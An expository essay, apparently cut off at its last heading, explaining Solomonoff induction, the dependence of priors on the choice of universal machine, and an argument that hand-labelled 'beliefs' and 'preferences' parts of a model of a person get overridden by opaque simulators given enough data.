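# Solomonoff induction and the limits of hand-designed model structure

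## Programs as hypotheses, and the argument about legible parts

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical account of prediction. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of a stream of data, initially gives short programs more weight than long ones, and adjusts the weights as data come in. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), a founder of algorithmic information theory, set it out in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). No computer can carry out the method exactly, but researchers use it as an idealisation of inference with no restriction to a particular family of models and no limit on computing time.

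People who build models often name the parts. One block of parameters might be called "preferences" and another "beliefs about the world". After a computer adjusts the parameters to fit data, the names may no longer describe what the blocks hold. An argument from an online discussion uses Solomonoff induction to support the claim that, with enough computing power, the names will not fit, and it includes a proposed remedy. The argument is only two paragraphs and a postscript long, but it depends on several technical ideas.

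### Codes, programs and complexity

A code assigns a string of bits (zeros and ones) to each possible message. Suppose a weather station sends 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split 0110100 in only one way, as sun, rain, cloud, sun. Such codes are called prefix-free. If each codeword of n bits is given a weight of 2^−n, the weights in a prefix-free code cannot add up to more than one, which limits how many codewords can be short. In the weather code, the weights are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. A codeword of n bits therefore corresponds to a probability of 2^−n, and the ideal codeword for an event of probability p has about −log₂ p bits.

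A prefix-free code can include strings of any length if each one marks where it ends. Leonid Levin's dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (1971), uses a simple method that writes every bit twice and finishes with 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. A string of 1,000 bits then takes 2,002. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a code that gives the length first and needs only about 1,019 bits for the same string. Description length, the number of bits it takes to state a hypothesis or some data, therefore always depends on the code.

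The most general code allows any computer program to serve as a description. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits each. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly contains the whole sequence written out. In the third, zeros outnumber ones by about four to one, with no other pattern. An efficient code uses about 0.72 bits per symbol for such a sequence, which compresses it to about 7,200 bits. A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts, and no program can compute this number for every sequence.

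"Shortest program" has no meaning until we specify the machine that runs it. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a universal machine as one that can imitate any other machine T: there is a string p such that, for every input x, the universal machine given p followed by x produces the same output as T given x. For example, a computer that understands only C can run Python programs once it has read a Python interpreter written in C, which plays the role of p. The interpreter adds to the program's length, so a hypothesis that is 200 bits long on one machine may be much longer on another, and the choice of machine determines which hypotheses are short. For any two universal machines, the difference stays below a constant whatever the data, but the theory does not guarantee that this constant is small.

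### The Solomonoff prior

Imagine feeding a universal machine with coin tosses instead of a program that somebody wrote. A particular program of n bits turns up at the start of the random input with probability 2^−n. The Solomonoff prior uses these numbers as weights: each program counts for 2 to the minus its length in bits on the chosen universal machine. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025),

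M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p for which U(p) begins with x,

where U is the universal machine and ℓ(p) is the length of p. To predict the next bit, one divides: the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x).

A toy machine with only three programs illustrates the mechanism. A 3-bit program prints 0 forever, a 5-bit program repeats 01, and a 6-bit program repeats 0001. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. The data 000 rule out the 01 program, whose output begins 010. The all-zeros program has eight times the weight of the 0001 program, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. If the next bit is 1 instead, the all-zeros program is also ruled out, and the 0001 program has all the weight, although it started with the least. On a real universal machine, infinitely many longer programs would also fit the data, and each would keep a little weight.

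Most interesting hypotheses give probabilities rather than certainties, and the prior is then a weighted mixture of them. Bayesian updating shifts the weights gradually, whereas the toy example eliminates hypotheses outright. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the latest observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), describe the components of the mixture as "experts", one for every computable environment, so that some expert does well in each.

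Solomonoff's presentation fell short of this. He issued a first report in November 1960, according to Gács and Vitányi's *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011). Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that Solomonoff was looking for a prior and that what is now called Kolmogorov complexity was a side product. In the abstract of his 1964 paper, Solomonoff offers four models of induction and acknowledges that he has few rigorous results.

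Levin, Kolmogorov's student, made the idea rigorous, but he had to work around the fact that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. Levin therefore widened the class of hypotheses to distributions that a program can approximate from below, and whose probabilities may add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. This wider class has a universal member, which gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it.

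Even so, the next-bit predictions are not computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but with no indication of how close they are. Sterkenburg argues that every predictor that can be run has restrictive assumptions built in, and that every such predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine. Calling a trained model "approximately Solomonoff" therefore gives very little information about how it will behave.

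### Log loss and the two-part code

Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and a correct certainty costs nothing. Since updating multiplies weights by these same probabilities, every bit of log loss halves the weight of a hypothesis. A program of ℓ bits whose log loss so far totals L has a weight, before rescaling, of

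2^−(ℓ + L).

One bit of extra program and one bit of extra error count exactly the same.

The sum ℓ + L is also the length of a two-part code, which describes data by first stating a model and then stating the data with the model's help. Grünwald writes this length as L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D is the data. The second term equals −log P(D|H), which is the total log loss. For his lopsided sequence, suppose that stating "a 1 comes up one time in five" takes ten bits more than stating "the coin is fair". After 20 observations, four of them ones, the fair-coin description takes 20 bits and the lopsided one about 24, so the fair-coin description is shorter. After 10,000 observations with 2,000 ones, the fair-coin description takes 10,000 bits and the lopsided one about 7,229. The lopsided description is now shorter because its ten extra bits for the model are counted only once,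 while the bits it saves on the data grow with the number of observations.

The ten bits depend on the choice of code. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which threatens to make the procedure arbitrary. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that for large models such as neural networks, somebody also has to choose how precisely to write down each parameter, and this choice affects the trade-off.

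A bad choice can do only limited damage. Sterkenburg proves that on any sequence, the total log loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any one component by at most −log₂ of the component's starting weight. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of a 1,000-bit program by at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is. The bound holds because the mixture is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them.

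### A model of a person, with labels

In a hand-designed model, the designer chooses the parts and how they connect, and the numbers are fitted to data. For example, a model might predict whether Anna will carry an umbrella each morning. One group of parameters, labelled "world model", turns the look of the sky and the date into Anna's estimate of the chance of rain. Another group, labelled "preferences", represents how much she minds getting wet and how much she minds carrying things. The model predicts the action that best satisfies those preferences, given that estimate. Both groups are legible parts, components that the designer gave a meaning people can understand. A fitting procedure then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the log loss on Anna's recorded choices.

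The records show what Anna did but not what she believed, so the procedure fits the "world model" only to her umbrella use. Suppose she takes the umbrella every Tuesday, whatever the weather, because a colleague borrows it that day. The designer didn't include a part for this habit, but the date is among the inputs, and raising the "chance of rain" on Tuesdays improves the fit. The fitted model predicts better, but a parameter meant to represent Anna's belief about the weather now encodes her colleague's borrowing, so its label is wrong. The procedure worked correctly, since it minimised the error the designer specified.

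### The argument

Charlie Steiner made the general point in a comment on *Selection Theorems*, which John Wentworth posted as johnswentworth on the forum LessWrong on 28 September 2021. The post proposes a search for theorems about which internal structures, such as goals and world models, natural selection or machine learning will tend to produce in agents. In the comments, Steiner and Wentworth disagreed about how freely a modeller may choose the form in which to describe a person. Steiner's argument is the final comment in that exchange. He offers it tentatively, as something that "might be related", and allows that it may not be the problem Wentworth has in mind.

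Steiner considers a model whose designer labels some parameters "world model" and others "preferences", then simply trains the model to minimise error. After training, the parameters need not match their labels. Steiner expects that training with a lot of computing power will find a way to encode an accurate simulation of the human in the parameters, bypassing the simplifications the designer wanted. In terms of Solomonoff induction, specifying legible parts that one cannot train separately is "kind of like choosing a universal Turing machine made of human-legible parts", and a powerful enough inductor will still simulate the world in a highly accurate and therefore illegible way. Such a hypothesis, called an opaque simulator, predicts by detailed simulation and has no parts that match human concepts. Steiner proposes leaving the constraints on the parts alone and changing how inference trades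 complexity against error. In a postscript, Steiner suggests counting error with a time constant.

The comment runs together three claims that can stand or fall separately:

1. Labels on the parts of a model act only as a prior.
2. With enough data and computing power, inference that rewards accuracy overrides this prior in favour of an opaque simulator.
3. A different trade-off between complexity and error would prevent this.

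The claim that labels act as a prior is well supported for universal machines. Sterkenburg explains that, in Levin's framework, choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the starting weights of the mixture. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) recommends using the choice of machine to supply prior information and so reduce the amount of training data needed. The claim is less secure for hand-designed models. The choice of universal machine can lengthen a hypothesis but never exclude it, whereas a model with a fixed set of parts may have no setting that amounts to a simulation of Anna. The simulation would then have a weight of zero, which no amount of data could raise. The analogy therefore works only if the legible parts are flexible enough to contain a simulator.

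The 2013 paper agrees with Steiner that enough data will swamp differences between priors, and the bound on the mixture's log loss supports this. But the bound concerns accuracy, not legibility. If some setting of the legible model matches the process that produced the data, a longer program can't predict better by simulating in more detail. So Steiner's conclusion requires misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model matches that process. It also requires the more accurate hypotheses to be opaque, which Steiner takes for granted in writing "therefore". Steiner's comment is also about the limit of computing power, while the theorem is about the amount of data. More data increases the advantage of a better hypothesis, but finding and running that hypothesis depends on computing power.

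The two-part code already penalises complexity, counting each bit of the model the same as a bit of error. But if Steiner is right, that penalty stays fixed while the total error keeps growing, and a new trade-off would have to change this. Such a trade-off might well keep a huge simulation of Anna out of the model. It is much less clear that it would exclude the Tuesday umbrella, which takes only a few bits to encode and still spoils the label.

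## How the choice of universal machine sets the prior

A designer who wants a predictor to favour legible hypotheses can choose a universal machine on which those hypotheses have short programs. The invariance theorem, a basic result of algorithmic information theory, limits the effect of this choice by bounding how much the length of the shortest program for any string can differ between two universal machines.

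### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Because U is universal in Solomonoff's sense, which *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) sets beside Kolmogorov's, it can run any of V's programs after reading a fixed interpreter v. Suppose that the shortest program for some data has 500 bits on V and that the interpreter has 2,000. Putting the interpreter in front of the program makes a 2,500-bit program that prints the same data on U. U may have a shorter program for the data, but its shortest one can't be longer than that. If K_U(s) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string s on U, and |v| is the length of v, then

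K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + |v|.

V is universal as well, so it has an interpreter u for U, and K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + |u|. Let c be the length of the longer interpreter. Then

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c for every string s.

If we choose the two machines before the string, c is fixed, and its effect per symbol shrinks as the string grows. With c = 2,000 and a string of a million symbols, the two complexities differ by at most 0.002 bits per symbol. But Sterkenburg points out that if we choose the string first, we can then pick machines that make the complexities differ by any amount.

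Such a machine is easy to build. Let s be a string whose complexity on U is a million bits, and define a machine W with two rules. The one-bit program 1 prints s, and any program that begins with 0 makes W run the remaining bits as U would. W is universal because it can run every program for U, with one extra bit at the start. The complexity of s on W is one bit. The theorem still holds, but an interpreter for W on U has to contain a description of s, so c is now about a million. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this possibility a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in specially designed cases. A machine made of legible parts is also specially designed, though with the better aim of being understandable.

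A constant difference in program length also becomes a much larger constant factor in probability. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that switching to a machine that needs a c-bit interpreter can multiply a hypothesis's prior weight by up to 4^c. A factor of 2^c comes from the change in the hypothesis's length, and another 2^c from rescaling all the weights to sum to one. Even a 20-bit interpreter, far shorter than any real one, allows a factor of about a trillion. The paper concludes that a predictor trained on one machine's prior keeps the same form of average-case guarantee under another's, though the constants may be very large.

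### Predicting after a run of zeros

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what a Solomonoff predictor expects after a long run of zeros. In Python, a two-line program can print zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones is longer because it needs a counter and a second loop. On a machine that resembles Python in this way, which Neth calls "natural", another zero is more likely to come next. On a "gruesome" machine, the program that switches is shorter. The definition of a universal machine allows both kinds, because whoever defines a programming language decides which operations are primitive.

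The word comes from "grue", a colour that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Things are grue if they are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" only to people whose language has a word for green and none for grue.

Suppose the all-zeros program is 5 bits long on the natural machine and the switching program is 12, and suppose these lengths are reversed on the gruesome machine. If we ignore all other programs, the favoured hypothesis on each machine has 2^7 = 128 times the weight of its rival. Both hypotheses fit ten zeros perfectly, so observing them doesn't change the ratio. The natural machine then gives the next zero a probability of 128/129, or about 99.2%, and the gruesome machine gives it about 0.8%. An eleventh zero would eliminate the switching program on both machines,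 but a different gruesome machine could favour a switch after a thousand zeros. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that, for short sequences, some universal machine predicts any continuation one names. The same is true for any finite sequence, provided that one chooses the machine after specifying the sequence and its continuation.

### A machine is a list of weights

The previous section described the Solomonoff prior both as the output of a machine fed with coin tosses and as a weighted mixture of hypotheses. Researchers had long known that these two constructions agree up to a constant factor. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that they define exactly the same set of priors.

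One direction of the proof starts from a machine and recovers the weights. Each program that produces output on a universal machine consists of a codeword I(i), which selects a machine T_i, followed by an input for T_i. Random tosses begin with I(i) with probability 2^−|I(i)|, and the tosses after that act as random input to T_i. So

M(x) = Σ 2^−|I(i)| λ_i(x), summed over all i,

where λ_i(x) is the probability that T_i, given random input, produces output beginning with x. Each λ_i is a hypothesis about the data, and the length of its codeword determines its weight.

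One can also start with the weights and build a machine from them. If a hypothesis is to have weight 3/8, it can have two codewords, one of two bits and one of three, since 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8. The same method works for every hypothesis, with infinitely many codewords if necessary. Because the weights add up to no more than one, all the codewords fit in a prefix-free code. A machine that reads a codeword and then runs the corresponding hypothesis on the rest of its input is universal, and its Solomonoff prior is the mixture with the chosen weights. The weights only have to be positive, and a program must be able to approximate them from below.

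A program's random bits need not come from a fair coin. Sterkenburg (2015) proves in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* that varying the machine yields the same set of priors with any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. With a biased coin, a program's probability no longer depends only on its length. The rule that shorter programs are more probable is therefore one way of describing these priors, and others fit equally well.

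Steiner compared specifying legible parts to choosing a universal machine made of them. If a program starts with 0, such a machine might read the next 40 bits as settings for Anna's "world model" and "preferences". If it starts with a particular 1,000-bit escape code, the machine would run the rest as an ordinary program. A legible model of Anna would then take 41 bits, and an opaque simulator that takes a million bits on an ordinary machine would take 1,001,000. The designer can make the escape code longer, but it must be finite or the machine stops being universal. The better the simulator predicts compared with the legible model, the fewer observations it takes to outweigh the extra bits.

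The prior depends only on the lengths of the codewords for each hypothesis, so it would be the same if the machine looked up its hypotheses in a scrambled, unreadable table with codewords of the same lengths. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly observe that machines that behave identically give identical complexities however they are built, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme. Steiner's first claim, that labels act only as a prior, therefore holds strictly for universal machines. The meaning of a part affects inference only through the number of bits the designer saves in encoding hypotheses that use it.

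### Whether data make the choice harmless

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to convergence. Every Solomonoff prior gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other Solomonoff prior gives it, so any two of them assign probability zero to the same events. Neth combines this fact with David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem. As the data accumulate, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any event shrinks to zero with probability one, so the predictions of the natural and the gruesome predictor should eventually converge.

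Convergence "with probability one" allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg reports that for every pair of Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. Neth treats this as a normal feature of Bayesian convergence theorems. A more important limitation is that the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular finite stage, such as the first ten zeros or the first thousand emeralds.

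The theorem covers only predictions, not the programs that produce them, which leaves a further gap for a designer who cares about labels. Two hypotheses that always give the same probabilities keep the same ratio of weights however much data comes in. One program might explain Anna's Tuesday umbrella by a belief that Tuesdays are wet, and another by her habit of lending it to a colleague. If the data record only whether she carries an umbrella, both programs can fit equally well. A machine on which the first is ten bits shorter gives it 1,024 times the weight of the second, and more records of the same kind will never change that. Predictors built on different machines could therefore converge on the same predictions and still favour different explanations. The fixed ratio helps the designer only if the intended explanation has the shorter program.

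*Realism about the external world* (2026) is stricter and counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Theorems in algorithmic information theory already follow this rule, as the paper notes. But the rule greatly limits the theory, which then predicts neither the eleventh symbol after ten zeros nor whether a legible model of Anna is simpler than a simulation of her.

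### Starting from what is already known

In practice, nobody predicts without background knowledge, and Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways of supplying this knowledge, y. The first is to give y to the machine as extra input when measuring the complexity of each hypothesis. This can shorten a hypothesis but never lengthen it, since a program can ignore the input. The second is to put y in front of the data x and predict how the combined string yx continues. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent. They argue that if y contained all of science, the combined string would be so long that the choice of machine would have little effect on the predictions.

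This remedy works only for someone who fixed the machine before seeing y. Someone still free to choose can pick a machine to suit the prediction they want, because yx is a finite string and, for any given continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. The remedy is also, in a sense, another case of the same problem. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), one can build a finite body of background knowledge into a new universal machine, which then behaves without the extra input exactly as the old machine did with it.

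That paper recommends agreeing on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Anyone could still write hypotheses in a preferred language by including an interpreter for it in their background knowledge. For the model of Anna, this would make the designer's bias explicit, since the interpreter for "beliefs" and "preferences" would have a definite length. Agreeing on a machine would not show that it ranks hypotheses correctly. And background knowledge about people could shorten both programs that simulate Anna and programs that describe her in legible terms.

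### The search for natural machines

Many people's first objection to the gruesome machine is that it is rigged. Rathmanner and Hutter would call a machine natural if it does not make arbitrary complex strings look simple. They suggest assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out, as a practical candidate. Building a long number into a new programming language does not make the number any simpler by this measure, because the compiled program still contains it in full. Formally, they require a natural machine to have a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that picking the most natural one would be circular.

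Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between a candidate machine and a reference machine. One direction is not enough, because the machine W above needs just one extra bit to run U's programs, while U needs about a million to imitate W. The two-way test excludes W, but not the machine that favours a switch after ten zeros, which differs from its natural counterpart only in the lengths of two short programs and so passes with short interpreters. Leike and Hutter add that the test merely moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

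In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to eliminate the need for a reference machine. Müller's idea was that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so a computer could be weighted by how easily other computers emulate it. The method uses a process that moves at random between universal computers, favoring those with short interpreters. If this process had a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that further moves leave unchanged, it would assign a probability to each computer, and so to each string, without anyone having to choose a machine. Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all computers. A random walk on an endless line also lacks one, because the chance of finding the walker at any particular spot shrinks toward zero over time. Müller argues that the reason for the failure suggests every other attempt to remove the machine-dependent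 constants must fail too. Restricting the process to a subclass of computers can remove part of the dependence in some situations, but the subclass must still be chosen.

### Averaging over machines

If no machine deserves to be singled out, one might use all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, assigns a share h(U) to each universal machine U, with every share positive, and predicts with the average of their priors:

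P(x) = Σ h(U) M_U(x), summed over all universal machines U.

Each M_U is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, so the average is too. By the result of Wood and colleagues, the average is therefore the Solomonoff prior of some single machine. Young proves this and the converse, that every Solomonoff prior is such an average, so averaging does not rule out any of these priors, including the gruesome ones.

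In the earlier example, the chance of an eleventh zero is exactly one half if the natural and the gruesome machine have equal shares, and about 89% if the natural machine has nine tenths. Choosing the shares is now the arbitrary step, and it needs as much justification as choosing a machine did. Young concludes that a useful class of natural machines, if there is one, must restrict the weights that people may put on machines.

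Averaging does add a way to learn the machine from data. After each batch, Young multiplies each machine's share by the probability that machine assigned to the batch. The average's log loss exceeds that of the machine that generated the data by at most −log₂ of that machine's share. After any such update, the average is again the prior of some universal machine, so in this idealisation training a model is equivalent to changing its machine. If a designer initially gives the legible machine a share of 99% and spreads the rest over all the others, records of many people's behaviour can undo that choice.

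### Neth's dilemma

No computer can run the predictor assumed so far. A search for the shortest program that prints some data will turn up programs that are still running, and there is no general method for telling which of them would eventually print the data. The usual response is to limit the running time and use the shortest program that prints the data within that limit. As the limit rises, the length of that program approaches the data's true complexity.

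Neth argues that anyone who gives this response has to abandon the appeal to convergence. An approximation that people can use must be a computable probability distribution. The previous section showed how to build, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence whose next bit never gets a probability above one half, so the predictor gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. A different approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. The two then differ on which events have probability zero, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies.

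In a simple example from Neth, one predictor always gives a 1 a probability of one half, and the sequence that defeats it in this way is all zeros. A second predictor is certain of zeros from the start. If the data are all zeros, the first predictor keeps giving the next zero a probability of one half and the second keeps giving it a probability of one, however long the data run. More generally, Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives a positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to shared evidence that drives the two towards complete disagreement. Two approximations may keep disagreeing like this whether they are based on different machines or use different methods for the same machine.

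One response is to accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. But then all of them would rule out some computable pattern in advance, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to need no such assumption. Another is that a reasoner can hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only to report it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it can't compute.

The dilemma weakens one argument for Steiner's conclusion. Any model fitted to Anna's behaviour runs on a real computer, so the convergence theorem does not guarantee that data will eventually remove the designer's bias. The bound on log loss from the previous section does hold for computable mixtures. But it covers the simulation of Anna only if the mixture includes that simulation, and a computable predictor cannot guarantee that.

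### A bad prior in an agent that acts

A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not its guess was right. For a deterministic computable sequence, this keeps the total number of errors below a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine can add only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that this limit no longer holds when a system's actions determine what it sees. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which predicts the results of its actions with a universal mixture and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less.

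Leike and Hutter begin with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and any ordinary universal mixture. They add an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent first departs from it. The new environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. The result is again a Solomonoff-type prior, which they call dogmatic.

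As long as the agent follows the policy, the two components make identical predictions, so their weights keep the ratio 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment permanently holds about 99% of the weight. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 0.0099, the remaining weight times the highest possible reward. If the policy's value under the ordinary mixture is above 0.01, following it is the best choice, and the agent never collects the evidence that would show the punishment isn't real. Suppose the task is to guess bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the policy gets every third bit right. The agent will follow the policy and do worse than random guessing. It stops only if the policy's expected future reward becomes very low, or if it considers just the next reward and so gives no weight to later punishment.

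Leike and Hutter suggest that a search for natural machines should treat the dogmatic machine as unnatural, but the interpreter test would have trouble ruling it out, because both interpreters are short when the policy is as simple as doing nothing. For ε = 1/1000, the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the interpreter needs only a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, up to a constant.

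Adding deliberate exploration removes the trap. An agent that Tor Lattimore described in 2013 approaches the best achievable reward on average, whatever universal machine it uses, but only by taking actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

A model fitted to records of Anna's mornings does not face this trap, because it only predicts passively. A system that chose which questions to ask her, and used the answers to improve its model, might fall into it, because its prior could steer it away from the questions that would reveal the colleague and the borrowed umbrella.

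### No guidance on which bias to choose

Sterkenburg concludes in the 2026 chapter that the theory gives no grounds for choosing one inductive bias over another. Solomonoff predictors are distinctive because each eventually learns every computable pattern, which it can do because it gives every hypothesis some fixed share of probability. This is true whatever the machine, so it cannot be a reason to prefer one machine to another. Someone who argues for a particular machine has to bring in other considerations, and is then arguing for a particular inductive bias in the ordinary way. Computable approximations do not solve the problem, since all of them lose the property that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

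Rathmanner and Hutter defend the ideal by comparing it to perfect chess. Searching every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move. No computer can do this, but programs that search part of the way play very well. The comparison is imperfect because a chess position has one true value for programs to approximate, whereas each universal machine defines a different ideal.

Sterkenburg applies the criticism to a 2025 study of neural networks by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They found that networks with randomly sampled parameters tend to compute simple functions, where "simple" means easy to compress with a standard method. Sterkenburg regards the finding as interesting and possibly significant, but sees no gain in treating this bias as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. To explain why networks predict well, one would still have to show which kinds of data suit this bias.

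The theory does not identify a correct universal machine, so nobody can object that the designer of a legible model has departed from it by choosing a machine made of "beliefs" and "preferences". But the theory also gives no reason to assign those parts short codes, so the designer has to justify doing so with evidence that people's behaviour fits such a description.

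## When evidence overrides the legible parts

The legible model of Anna starts with more weight than an opaque simulator because its code is shorter. If the simulator predicts better on average, this lead shrinks as observations come in. How long the lead lasts depends on its initial size in bits and on how much better the simulator predicts each observation on average.

### The dominance bound

As noted earlier, a mixture of hypotheses can't do much worse than any one of its members. The proof uses the fact that a predictor's log losses on successive observations add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, because that probability is the product of the separate ones. Let μ_i(x) be the probability that hypothesis i gives to a sequence x, and let w_i be its prior weight. The mixture gives x the probability

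ξ(x) = w_1 μ_1(x) + w_2 μ_2(x) + …

No term is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w_i μ_i(x) for every i. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ_i(x) − log₂ w_i.

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of hypothesis i. The mixture's loss therefore never exceeds that of hypothesis i by more than −log₂ w_i bits. For a program of ℓ bits with weight 2^−ℓ, that is ℓ bits. Sterkenburg, who gives this proof, calls the difference between the two losses "regret". The bound holds on every sequence, and the proof doesn't assume that hypothesis i, or any other, is true. Even if a simulator of Anna were wrong about her in many ways, the mixture would still be guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the simulator.

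Because the allowance is fixed, Young can show that the average excess error on a growing dataset goes to zero. For example, a simulator of 10^9 bits allows the mixture 10^9 bits of extra loss, which is 0.001 bit per observation after 10^12 observations.

Suppose the legible model loses 0.01 bit more per observation than the simulator. After more than 10^11 observations, it is more than 10^9 bits behind the simulator. The mixture can't be that far behind, so by then it must have a lower total loss than the legible model, and other hypotheses must have influenced its predictions. The bound doesn't identify these hypotheses, which might include the simulator or a better legible model.

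### The crossover point

To compare two particular hypotheses, we can use their posterior odds. Let the legible model have ℓ_L bits and the simulator ℓ_S bits, and let A(n) and B(n) be their total log losses after n observations. Each bit of length and each bit of loss halves a hypothesis's weight, so

log₂(simulator's weight / legible model's weight) = A(n) − B(n) − (ℓ_S − ℓ_L).

If the legible model has an excess loss rate of r bits per observation, then A(n) − B(n) = rn. The two weights are equal at the crossover point

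n* = (ℓ_S − ℓ_L) / r.

Suppose a legible model is 10^4 bits long, a simulator is 10^9 bits long, and the legible model loses an extra 0.01 bit per observation. The crossover comes after (10^9 − 10^4)/0.01 observations, or almost exactly 10^11. At one observation each morning, that would take about 270 million years. A simulator that covered people in general could reach the crossover much sooner, since one record a day from each of eight billion people adds up to 10^11 in under two weeks.

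The designer could respond by choosing a universal machine on which the simulator's program is a further 10^9 bits longer. This divides the simulator's prior weight relative to the legible model by 2^1,000,000,000, but it only doubles the wait, moving the crossover to about 2 × 10^11. Improving the legible model until its excess loss rate fell to 0.005 bit would produce the same delay. Any increase in program length fixed in advance can postpone the crossover but not prevent it.

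The takeover itself is quick. At 0.01 bit per observation, the odds shift by a factor of two every 100 observations, so on average they go from 1,000 to 1 against the simulator to 1,000 to 1 in its favour within about 2,000 observations. Someone watching only the weights would see almost no sign of it during the first 99.99% of the wait.

*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) compares two simple models on the text of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the character before it, and the other uses the previous two. The second has many more probabilities to learn, so it predicts worse at first and is about 40,000 bits behind after 100,000 characters. It then predicts better, gaining roughly 0.19 bit per character, and catches up at about 310,000 characters. During those 210,000 characters, a Bayesian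 mixture of the two still predicts like the simpler model, although the richer one is already better.

Van Erven and colleagues avoid the delay with a mixture that gives prior weight to switching from one model to another partway through the data. It begins to follow the richer model almost as soon as that model becomes the better predictor. This works because the richer model was behind only from having to learn, and it had largely finished learning by then. The same method would not make the simulator of Anna take over any sooner, because the simulator is held back by the length of its program. Any hypothesis that switches to the simulator has to contain it, so those 10^9 bits still count toward the hypothesis's length.

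### Small corrections arrive first

A universal mixture contains many hypotheses between the legible model and the full simulator, and the crossover formula applies to each. Suppose the legible model gives even odds that Anna takes her umbrella on Tuesdays, but she always does. The model loses one bit every Tuesday. A correction that takes 30 bits to specify and predicts the umbrella with near certainty overtakes the uncorrected model after about 30 Tuesdays, or seven months.

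Corrections like this one also delay the point at which the simulator overtakes the model, because they already provide some of the improvement in prediction that would offset the simulator's length. If a million bits of corrections reduce the excess loss from 0.01 to 0.001 bit per observation, the simulator needs about 10^12 observations to overtake the corrected model, ten times as many as before. Steiner's comment describes the limit, where the mixture favours the simulator. Before that limit, the mixture is likely to favour a series of increasingly detailed models, and the first of them may already have made a label inaccurate.

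### When the conclusion holds

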